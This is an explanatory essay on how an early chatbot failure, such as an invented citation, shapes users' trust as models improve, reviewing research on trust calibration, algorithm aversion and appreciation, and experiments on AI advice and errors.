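# How one early failure shapes users' long-term trust in AI as models improve

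## What is being claimed when people say an early failure spoils trust?

Researchers who study trust in automation examine when people rely on machines, when they refuse to, and whether those choices are justified. Early studies covered autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Chatbots complicate this because their makers keep replacing the model behind the product, often under the same name. A person who saw one model fail badly may still judge its successors by that failure years later.

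In an invented case, a local historian named Joan asked a chatbot in 2023 for sources on the closing of a canal. It listed an article with an author, volume and page numbers in a real journal, but the article did not exist. Joan had used the chatbot four or five times before then. She has hardly used any chatbot since, and when friends recommend a newer model in late 2026, she tells them that these programs make things up.

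People who tell a story like this usually mean that Joan stays away because of what happened at the start. That explanation has five links.

1. The user notices the failure.
2. The failure lowers her trust by more than it should.
3. It does so more because it came early.
4. The loss lasts while the system improves.
5. The loss carries over to new versions.

Joan discovered that the article was invented only because she looked for it. If she had pasted the reference into a footnote without checking, she would have kept trusting the AI. The failure therefore has to be salient, meaning that the user notices and remembers it, whatever its consequences. It is early if it happens in the first few uses, before the user has seen a record of successes. If timing made no difference, an invented article in Joan's fiftieth session would have reduced her trust just as much. The damage might still last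 for years, but the usual claim about first impressions would be wrong.

Whether distrust lasts is also a separate question from whether it carries over to later models. Joan might forgive a chatbot that got better while she used it and still assume that the next model generation (a released model that replaces an earlier one) has the old fault. She might also give the new model a fair trial but never trust the old one again. The full claim requires every step to hold, so it can be much less likely than any single step. If each of five steps held in four cases out of five, given the ones before it, the full claim would be true of about one person in three.

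### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Most of this research takes its definitions from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, delegating a task or paying to use a system. Earlier writers had used "trust" for the attitude, for the willingness to take a risk and for the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

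How much people use a chatbot often doesn't reflect how much they trust it, because their circumstances also affect use. Suppose Joan rates chatbots 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness. One evening she has a chatbot translate a forty-page Dutch letter book because she can't read Dutch and has to give a talk in the morning. Her neighbour rates the same chatbot 6 out of 7 but never uses it, because he enjoys writing his own letters and writes them quickly. Joan would look like the sceptic if we measured trust with a questionnaire, but her neighbour would if we measured it by usage.

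*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews decades of work on automation and finds that real operators behave like this too. Some reported high trust but chose to work by hand, while others reported low trust but relied on poor automation anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. The paper concludes that a level of trust does not predict what a user will do. (It defines "reliance" more narrowly, as taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, which fits cockpits better than chatbots.) Joan's staying away and any distrust she feels are therefore each only weak evidence of the other.

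Whether an attitude or behaviour is good or bad depends on what the system can do. Lee and See call trust "calibrated" when it matches the system's capability, "overtrust" when it exceeds that capability, and "distrust" when it falls short. Both overtrust and distrust can cause problems. They cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

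Calibrated reliance applies the same test to behaviour. It means relying on a system where its present performance warrants it, and not elsewhere. Under-reliance is using a system less than its performance warrants, and over-reliance is using it more. Because the test is present performance, a user's unchanged behaviour can stop being calibrated when the system changes. Joan's refusal to take references from a chatbot may have been well calibrated in 2023 and may be under-reliance now. It may still be sensible if chatbots remain unreliable on obscure canals.

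Lee and See add two properties of trust that matter for systems that improve over time. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large gain in capability produces only a small gain in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. A user with high functional specificity can distrust a chatbot's references while trusting its translations, and a user with high temporal specificity revises her view when the system's performance changes. In these terms, the claim about early failures is that they leave people with trust that is low across the system's functions and slow to change.

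### How much should one failure count?

The usual standard for whether a failure lowers trust "more than it should" is Bayes' rule, which gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. A simple version treats a user's starting belief as a tally of *a* imagined successes and *b* imagined failures. The expected accuracy is then *a* / (*a* + *b*), with each real success adding one to *a* and each real failure adding one to *b*.

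Suppose Joan begins with a tally of 4 good answers and 1 failure, an expected accuracy of 80%. One more failure lowers her expectation to 67%. Had she first seen 45 more good answers, her expectation would have risen to 98%, and the same failure would have lowered it only to 96%. So even an unbiased user should lose more trust immediately after an early failure than after a late one. But if Joan keeps using the chatbot, the order should not matter in the end. If the failure comes first and the 45 good answers follow, she still finishes with 49 good answers and 2 failures, or 96%. To show that people give early evidence too much weight, which psychologists call primacy, an experimenter has to find a gap that remains after people have seen the same evidence in different orders.

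In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy was fixed for each task. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally overreact to what they see. People may still overreact to a single glaring error, as researchers on algorithm aversion (the avoidance of an algorithm that does better than the alternative) report.

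The tally also has a limit, because it is reliable only if accuracy stays fixed. Once a developer replaces the model, a failure from 2023 is evidence about a different system. Joan can still learn something from it, since the new model may come from the same company and share the old one's weaknesses, but it should count for less. How much less depends on how similar the two models are, which few users can know.

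### What researchers measure

Rating scales are the most common way to measure trust. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I can depend on this system", often from 1 to 7, or estimate how many answers out of a hundred the system will get right. Researchers can compare the estimate with the system's true accuracy, which they can't do with an agreement rating.

For reliance on numerical advice, researchers often use weight on advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

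weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Joan guesses that the canal carried 200 tons a day, the chatbot says 300, and she settles on 240. Her weight on advice is the 40 tons she moved divided by the 100 tons between her first guess and the advice, or 0.4. Zero means that she ignored the advice, and one means that she adopted it. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it doesn't measure whether moving was wise. A weight of 0.4 would be too high if the canal really carried 210 tons and too low if it carried 300.

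When the answers are choices instead of numbers, researchers measure agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the system's. Raw agreement overstates the system's influence, because people would have given many of the same answers alone. Suppose Joan and the chatbot agree from the start on 70 questions out of 100, and she switches to its answer on 10 of the other 30. Her agreement rate is 80%, but she switched in only a third of the cases where the advice could have changed her answer. Biswas and colleagues had participants either accept the AI's output or act on their own, and asked separately how accurate they thought it was. With both measures, a researcher can see whether people rely on the AI less when they come to think it is less accurate.

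Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for the system's help. It measures reliance in money, which makes it useful for studying customers, but it also depends on what they can afford and what free alternatives they have. A user who cancels a subscription after an error may have switched to a rival chatbot.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same event. An error may lower a user's trust rating by two points without changing how much weight the user gives the AI's advice. Whether the error "spoiled trust" then depends on which measure the researcher reports.

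### How quickly an impression goes out of date

Joan formed her opinion in 2023. Two series of figures, both starting later, give an idea of how much has changed.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 expert-vetted questions. The questions are designed so that looking things up is not enough to answer them, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in January 2025, the best score was 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 56.8% on its own and 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the test's results. Anthropic has since released newer models, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

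The other series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled humans need for it. In March 2025 the leading model's time horizon was about an hour. A blog post on the work, *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, gives 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Even at the slower pace, the length of task more than triples in a year. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe public models as still improving fast at work relevant to AI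 research and getting harder to measure.

These doublings are in human time, and equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise since March 2025 was above that easier range, so if anything the correction makes it more impressive. But the rise was measured on tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

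None of this shows that the fault Joan met has gone, since a model can answer far more expert questions and still invent an article about a canal. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required success on every repeat and variant, the average fell to 85.8%. Small error rates also add up with frequent use. If errors are independent, a person who asks 30 such questions of a model with 97% accuracy has about a 60% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

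Most of the wrong answers in that test involved reading images, so it is poor evidence about invented references. On those, Mollick (2026), an experienced user, gives the opinion in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the unevenness of the best models "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Models still fall short on other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's benchmark index, met the group's standard for its own employees. A much more modest test would be useful for Joan. She could ask a current model for fifty sources on canals and look them up.

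It is harder to find out whether people like Joan ever run that test. No published study appears to follow the same people from an early failure through several model generations, and most experiments on the separate links last under an hour. That is long enough to show participants an error, improve the system and watch what they do next, but too short to study what happens when someone gives up on a chatbot for two years and then hears from a friend that it has changed.

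## Do people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake?

If a librarian rather than a chatbot had sent Joan to an article that didn't exist, she would probably have assumed it was a slip and gone back to them the following week. If people forgive humans for errors that make them give up on machines, that is some evidence for the second link, that a failure lowers trust by more than it should. It isn't proof, because a machine's error could be a better predictor of future errors than a person's. A librarian who misreads a catalogue entry will usually read the next one correctly, while a faulty program may keep repeating the same error.

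The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which coined the term and reported five studies with 2,367 people in all.

### The experiments behind "algorithm aversion"

In Study 1, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read short profiles of real past applicants, with details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. The researchers told participants that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

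The researchers then split participants at random into four groups. The first made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each one. The second made no forecasts, but watched the model make 15 and saw the right answers. The third made forecasts and also saw the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then moved on to ten new applicants, and each forecast within 5 percentiles of the right answer earned a dollar. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

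The other studies changed the task, the payment or the human forecaster. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and were paid under one of three rules. Studies 3a and 3b replaced the applicants with US states, which participants ranked from 1 to 50 by number of departing airline passengers. They saw ten forecasts and then bet on one, earning a dollar for a perfect answer and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 used the applicants again, but participants chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

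The model outperformed people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the applicant task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better.

Study 3b was the largest, with 1,036 people. The shares below come from *Reproducing the original findings*, where a recount of the study's original data matched the published results. The confidence ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, are from the paper.

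| What participants had seen | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Only their own | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| Only the model's | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Seeing the model's forecasts reduced the share of people who bet on it from 57% to 43%. Seeing their own larger errors did not reliably change people's choices. The effect was bigger in some of the other studies. The paper's significance tests imply that in Study 1, people who saw both sets of forecasts were roughly 40 percentage points less likely to bet on the model than people who hadn't seen it perform. The gap was about 24 points in Study 4 and 13 in Study 3a. People who had seen the model make the better forecasts were still less likely to bet on it, although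 in Study 3a the difference was too small to rule out chance.

It is harder to say whether these people lost too much trust, because two of the paper's measures conflict. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6 right. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15, still more than twice the actual number. People who had seen only their own forecasts also halved their estimate of how many states they would rank exactly right, from about 17 to 8. By this measure, participants judged the model no more harshly than themselves and still overestimated both.

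The researchers also asked how many ranks off the forecasts would be on average. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 5.1 for the model, close to the true figure of about 4.4. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 6.5, so seeing the forecasts had made them overestimate the model's error by more. They put their own average error at 8.3, which was almost exactly right. Although they still thought the model was more accurate than they were, 58% of them bet on themselves. This was typical across the studies, where most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

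These studies don't quite test whether people punish a machine more for "the same mistake", because participants saw real forecasts and the model's errors were smaller on average. In Studies 1 to 3b, the human forecaster was the participant, who had a lifetime's experience of their own judgement but had seen only ten or fifteen of the model's forecasts, and so had good reason to revise their opinion of the model more. Study 4 is the fairer test because it compared the model with a stranger. Confidence in the stranger averaged 3.11 among control participants and 2.79 among those who had watched only the stranger. Confidence in the model averaged 3.30 among control participants and 2.86 among those who had watched only the model. The drop was larger for the model, but only slightly (0.44 against 0.32).

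The experiments have other limits when applied to Joan's case. They took about twenty minutes, showed participants a run of imperfect forecasts instead of one glaring failure, and kept the model the same throughout, so they don't show whether participants would have bet against it a month later or after an upgrade. The aversion also depends on what users are allowed to do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly.

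### Why a machine's error might count for more

In its review of earlier work, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) gives two possible reasons for the loss of reliance: people expect too much accuracy at the start, and they doubt that algorithms learn from their mistakes.

Psychologists call the first idea the perfect automation schema, a ready-made set of expectations that machines will work flawlessly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, suggest it as a reason people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. Errors stand out when people expect perfection, so they give them too much weight when estimating reliability.

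By Bayes' rule, the same mistake can lower trust in a machine much more than trust in a person if people expect a working machine to almost never err. Suppose Joan is 90% sure that her chatbot is sound, meaning it is right 99% of the time, and otherwise thinks it is broken and right half the time. A sound chatbot rarely errs, so one wrong answer cuts her confidence that it is sound to 15%, and the accuracy she expects from it falls from 94% to 57%. She is also 90% sure that her librarian is good, but she expects a good librarian to be right only 80% of the time and a poor one half the time. After the same wrong answer, she is still 78% sure that the librarian is good, and the accuracy she expects falls only from 77% to 73%.

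Joan has reasoned correctly in both cases, but she wrongly assumed that chatbots come in only two kinds, when the real one may be right 85% of the time. Under the same assumption, her trust would also recover quickly. After six right answers in a row, she would again be more than 90% sure the chatbot was sound.

The evidence that people hold such expectations is mixed. The untested participants in Study 3b, who expected 30 perfect rankings out of 50, fit the idea. So does a simulated X-ray experiment by Pop and colleagues, described by Zhang and colleagues, in which people with high expectations of the automation reacted more to changes in its reliability. But in a simulated warehouse, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable when it was always 75% reliable. Zhang and colleagues report that people told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those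 told 90% gave the most accurate estimates. If high expectations always led to harsh judgments, the 90% group should have been the most disappointed.

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a more direct test, in which people made loan decisions with help from a human, an AI or a conventional decision-support program. Those who experienced a failure strayed 50% further from the recommendations than those who received only correct ones, and the type of adviser made no difference. Trust was higher in the human (85 out of 100) than in the AI (76) or the program (78), the opposite of what the schema predicts. Even people who received only correct recommendations estimated their adviser's reliability at 86%, so they weren't assuming it was perfect.

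Dietvorst and colleagues also found that every group they asked thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. This counts against a related explanation, that people choose a human because they think only a human has a chance of getting the answer exactly right.

They found better support for the belief about learning. In all four studies that included the questions, participants on average rated the human above the model at "learning from mistakes" and "getting better with practice". They rated the model higher at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. These questions were exploratory, so the answers don't show that the belief caused the participants' choices. But it could explain them, since a person who can learn from an error is less likely to repeat it than a machine that can't.

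The belief was reasonable for the model in the experiment, which stayed fixed, but it is false of a product whose maker regularly replaces the model with a better one. Users can easily miss this because correcting a chatbot usually doesn't change the underlying model. Joan could point out the invented article on Monday, get another on Tuesday, and conclude that the chatbot never learns. The improvement comes when the company releases a new model, and it has little to do with Joan's complaint.

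### Before they see an error, many people prefer the algorithm

Researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the paper is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err. Their own participants, who had seen no errors, favored algorithmic advice over human advice.

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but half the participants read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. The average weight on advice (0 for ignoring it, 1 for adopting it) was 0.45 among participants told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among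 those told it came from people.

The same thing happened when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

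Another of their experiments borrowed the airline task and the control condition from Dietvorst and colleagues. Before seeing any forecasts, 88% of participants preferred to bet on the model over another person, and 66% preferred it to themselves. The difference suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is attachment to one's own judgement.

The two papers therefore describe different stages of the same process. On the airline task, 54% to 66% of people chose the model over their own judgment before they had seen it work, and 42% to 44% did so afterwards. The first range comes from two experiments with different participants, so the comparison is rough, but in both papers people start out willing to rely on an algorithm. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* also cites Prahl and Van Swol (2017) as evidence that people rely on algorithms less after errors, and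 Logg and colleagues note that participants in that study were quite willing to use algorithmic advice before they saw it fail.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still underuse it. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 others. Participants would have been most accurate if they had replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, giving it a weight of 1, but they gave it 0.34. They gave a single randomly chosen person's estimate 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been best. These participants underused the algorithm without having seen it fail, so low reliance alone is poor evidence of an earlier disappointment.

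Expertise also affects how much weight people give to advice. When 70 people working in US national security made forecasts with advice, they gave little weight to any of it, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. With algorithmic advice, they were less accurate than ordinary participants who listened to it. Joan knows canals well, so she may never have intended to give much weight to a chatbot's advice about them.

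### What later studies add

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for treating someone as an individual. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI when either condition fails.

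That is one way a failure could turn appreciation into aversion. If Joan preferred the chatbot because she thought it more capable than a librarian, an invented article could remove that reason. But the meta-analysis compares preferences for AI and for humans across tasks, and doesn't measure how much one error changes them.

A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research and found that people slightly preferred humans to AI on average (a standardised difference of 0.21). If we picked one response to a human and one to an AI at random, the response to the human would be more favourable about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

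Some recent experiments found no aversion to algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to economic questions didn't systematically favour the human ones. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people adopted investment advice from a human and an algorithm at about the same rate at first (56% and 58%), but by day 7 the algorithm's rate was 16 points higher. The participants came from an online work platform and may have been unusually comfortable with technology, but the result is still some evidence against the view that experience with an algorithm normally makes people distrust it.

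Few experiments give a human and a machine the same error and then track what people do. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) did this with a flood-protection game. In each of ten rounds, players forecast a river's height, saw advice, revised their forecast and lost money for every centimetre of error. Everyone saw the same advice, but 42 players were told it came from an algorithm and 45 were told it came from a human expert. The first piece of advice was so wrong that anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, while the other nine were good.

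The bad advice did not detectably reduce reliance on the algorithm more than on the expert. The estimated difference in how much reliance changed between rounds 1 and 2 was almost exactly zero, but with so few participants, the margin of error ran from about −0.26 to +0.28, on a measure that averaged 0.36 across the experiment. Reliance on either adviser could therefore have fallen much more than reliance on the other. Participants also began with similar expectations of the two advisers, so the study may have lacked the inflated expectations of algorithms that are supposed to cause a greater loss of trust.

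From round 2 to round 10, weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than weight on the expert's, or by 0.32 more after adjustment for people's initial expectations. The first estimate is statistically weak and the second somewhat stronger. This fits Joan's sums for someone who keeps playing after an error and sees the machine get things right. But no group received good advice from the start, so participants might have come to trust the algorithm more over time whatever happened in round 1. In every round they also saw the adviser's average past error, which chatbots rarely show and which would have helped them recognise the first forecast as an outlier.

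Two experiments from 2026 reached a different result about the immediate loss of trust. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of the research, participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, made a large error, and then either apologised or did not. When the adviser apologised, the weight participants gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. On this evidence, they acted as though they trusted the AI less than the human after the error, although their stated confidence in the advice showed no such difference.

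The timing of the failure may partly explain the disagreement with Leffrang and colleagues. In the apology experiments, people had time to start relying on the adviser before it failed, so they had more reliance to lose. In the flood game, the failure came first. The summary doesn't include sample sizes, so one or both results could also be flukes. I put more weight on the modest asymmetry in the 2015 studies than on either result.

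A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. Some participants instead read an apology that attributed the mistake to the AI's own limits, such as not yet supporting certain features in the image, with a hint that it would improve. Others read one that attributed the mistake to an outside cause, such as a lack of similar images in the information people had given the AI. In the weight task, the apology citing an outside cause restored more reliance than the one admitting limits, and it worked better for the AI than for the human expert. Neither kind of explanation made a difference to reliance in the attractiveness task.

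OwnYourAI's explanation is that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, the hint of future improvement failed because participants didn't believe it, which matches what participants told Dietvorst and colleagues about machines and learning. A company would then probably struggle to win Joan back by telling her that the next model is better.

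## Which kinds of failure change how much people rely on AI?

In the forecasting studies, participants learned the right answer after every forecast, so the machine's errors were hard to miss. Chatbot users are seldom shown the correct answer afterward, and they often ask about things they don't know, so a wrong date looks the same to them as a right one. As a result, many of a chatbot's errors don't reduce users' trust in it.

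Some of the errors people notice seem to reduce their reliance on AI more than others. Researchers have varied how many errors people see, how easy the failed task was and how confident the AI sounded, but the largest differences come from whether anyone tells people that the answer was wrong.

### When nobody says the answer was wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how people treat a conversational adviser with and without outcome feedback, which is information about the right answer given after a decision. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

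In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether true or false. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or never right. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

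| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation? | Switched to an adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The first two experiments ended with a question the participant was very unsure about, which is why so many people switched. Experiment 3 ended with the question that each person had answered correctly and felt surest about (95% sure on average), so the adviser's answer to it was always wrong. Experiment 3 is also the best test of feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned who got it.

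With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser with the better record. Without it, the gap in reliance, between 38% and 48%, was small enough to be chance. Learning about four errors therefore reduced reliance on the bad adviser by about 27 percentage points. Learning about four successes seems to have raised reliance on the good adviser by a similar amount, but this did not help people on this question. Two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of to follow an adviser that had been right four times.

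The people without feedback could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones. But those who had rejected false answers were no less likely to follow the adviser on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, if the chatbot gives Joan a date that looks wrong to her, she might keep the one she remembers and go on asking it other questions.

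People also sometimes follow an adviser they know is bad. In Experiment 1, participants with feedback rated the adviser that had never been right at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its answer to the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, since people had so little confidence in their own answers. Here too, a questionnaire and a measure of reliance would support different conclusions about the same people.

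Experiment 4 compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers who had the same instructions. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. This difference is weaker evidence of trust in AI than it seems, because the researchers didn't tell people which kind of adviser they had (though nearly everyone who had the AI guessed correctly), and the AI may have argued better. Its messages were about four times as long and contained much more mathematics.

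Errors reduced reliance on the AI more than reliance on the human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people switched to an AI that had always been right, and 55% switched to one that had been wrong twice in four conversations. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This fits the modest asymmetry in the forecasting studies, but reliance on the AI was higher without errors, so it had more room to drop, and the human advisers often gave poor explanations even when they were right.

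Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time when it first disagreed with them, before it had any track record. Four right answers raised this only to 90%, and the rise could be due to chance. This comparison slightly understates the effect of a good record, because the AI argued for the truth more often at the start than at the end. In a fairer comparison, with equal shares of true and false answers, a perfect record raised the rate from 74% to 90%. People therefore gained some trust, but they had most of it from the start.

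If that is typical, Joan's reliance may already have been close to its peak when she came across the invented article in her fourth or fifth session. But participants in these experiments earned nothing for being right, and their adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had chosen, true or false. Someone preparing a lecture might check more and learn more from what she found.

### How much does each extra error matter?

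*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance by how much people would pay to use an AI tool. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and get one, three or five of them wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. For each task, the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best bid is the amount the chance is worth to the bidder.

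Average bids for a chance to use the tool were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. More errors reduced reliance, but not by much. Bids fell by 22% between one error and five. If the tool's record was a good guide to its future performance, the value of that chance fell by 44%, from $0.45 at a 10% error rate to $0.25 at a 50% error rate.

People may have bid low because they doubted their own ability to write the instructions, but that should have reduced all the bids in proportion. The small sample of ten diagrams is a better reason for a weak reaction. Someone who started with Joan's tally of four imagined successes and one imagined failure would expect 87% accuracy after one error in ten and 60% after five, a relative fall of 31%. The participants reacted too little even by that standard, as did those in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues.

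No group saw a perfect tool, so the study can't isolate the effect of the first error. That error may do most of the damage, with the next four adding little. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives some support to this idea. Participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone lowered its rating by about 30 points, even when the person was barely visible, but participants rated it no higher for finding fifteen people than for finding one. If users judge chatbots the same way, a long run of good answers does little to raise their opinion, while a single bad one lowers it noticeably.

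### Failing at something easy

Early chatbots passed business-school exams but miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people read too much into such mistakes because they judge an AI's ability as they would a person's, which they call human projection.

When a person fails an easy problem, that is much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose a good maths student fails an easy problem 1% of the time and a weak student fails it 20% of the time. A failure is then 20 times as likely to come from the weak student. On a hard problem, which the good student fails 50% of the time and the weak student 90% of the time, a failure is less than twice as likely to come from the weak student. The same inference works for AI only if the problems that are hard for people are also hard for the AI.

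Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT (version 3.5, in August 2023) 414 problems from an international school maths test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults they recruited, and it failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard. Participants still expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest.

The researchers then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers and asked again how likely it was to solve a different problem. The 425 people who saw it fail lowered their estimates more if the problem was easy. The effect implies a difference of about 5 percentage points between failures on the easiest and hardest problems. The difference was about twice as large among people who were judging another person instead of ChatGPT. Projection explained only part of how people judged the AI in this experiment.

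A second experiment looked at what people did afterwards. Dewey is a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to one of a set of answers checked by staff. It is usually helpful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question and gives a good answer to a different one. The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges between Dewey and its users, in which the first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For half the participants, the useless answers were mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The others saw stranger mistakes, such as recommending a brand of baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two sets of mistakes as equally useless.

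People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust ratings fell 75% further. At the end, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. With so few users, this last result is fragile, but it is rare evidence of an error affecting behaviour after an experiment has ended.

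The article the chatbot invented for Joan was a strange mistake in this sense. A librarian might send her to the wrong volume, but one who made up an article, with an author and page numbers, would be a fraud. If Joan judged the chatbot as she would judge a librarian, she had good reason to stop asking it about anything. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly expected an AI that was good or bad at one task to be the same at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

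In Dreyfuss and Raux's model based on this idea, people hold one opinion of an AI's general ability and apply it to every task. As the technology improves, they adopt it later than they should because they ignore tasks it already does better than a person. Once their general opinion is high enough, they use it for everything, including tasks it does worse than a person.

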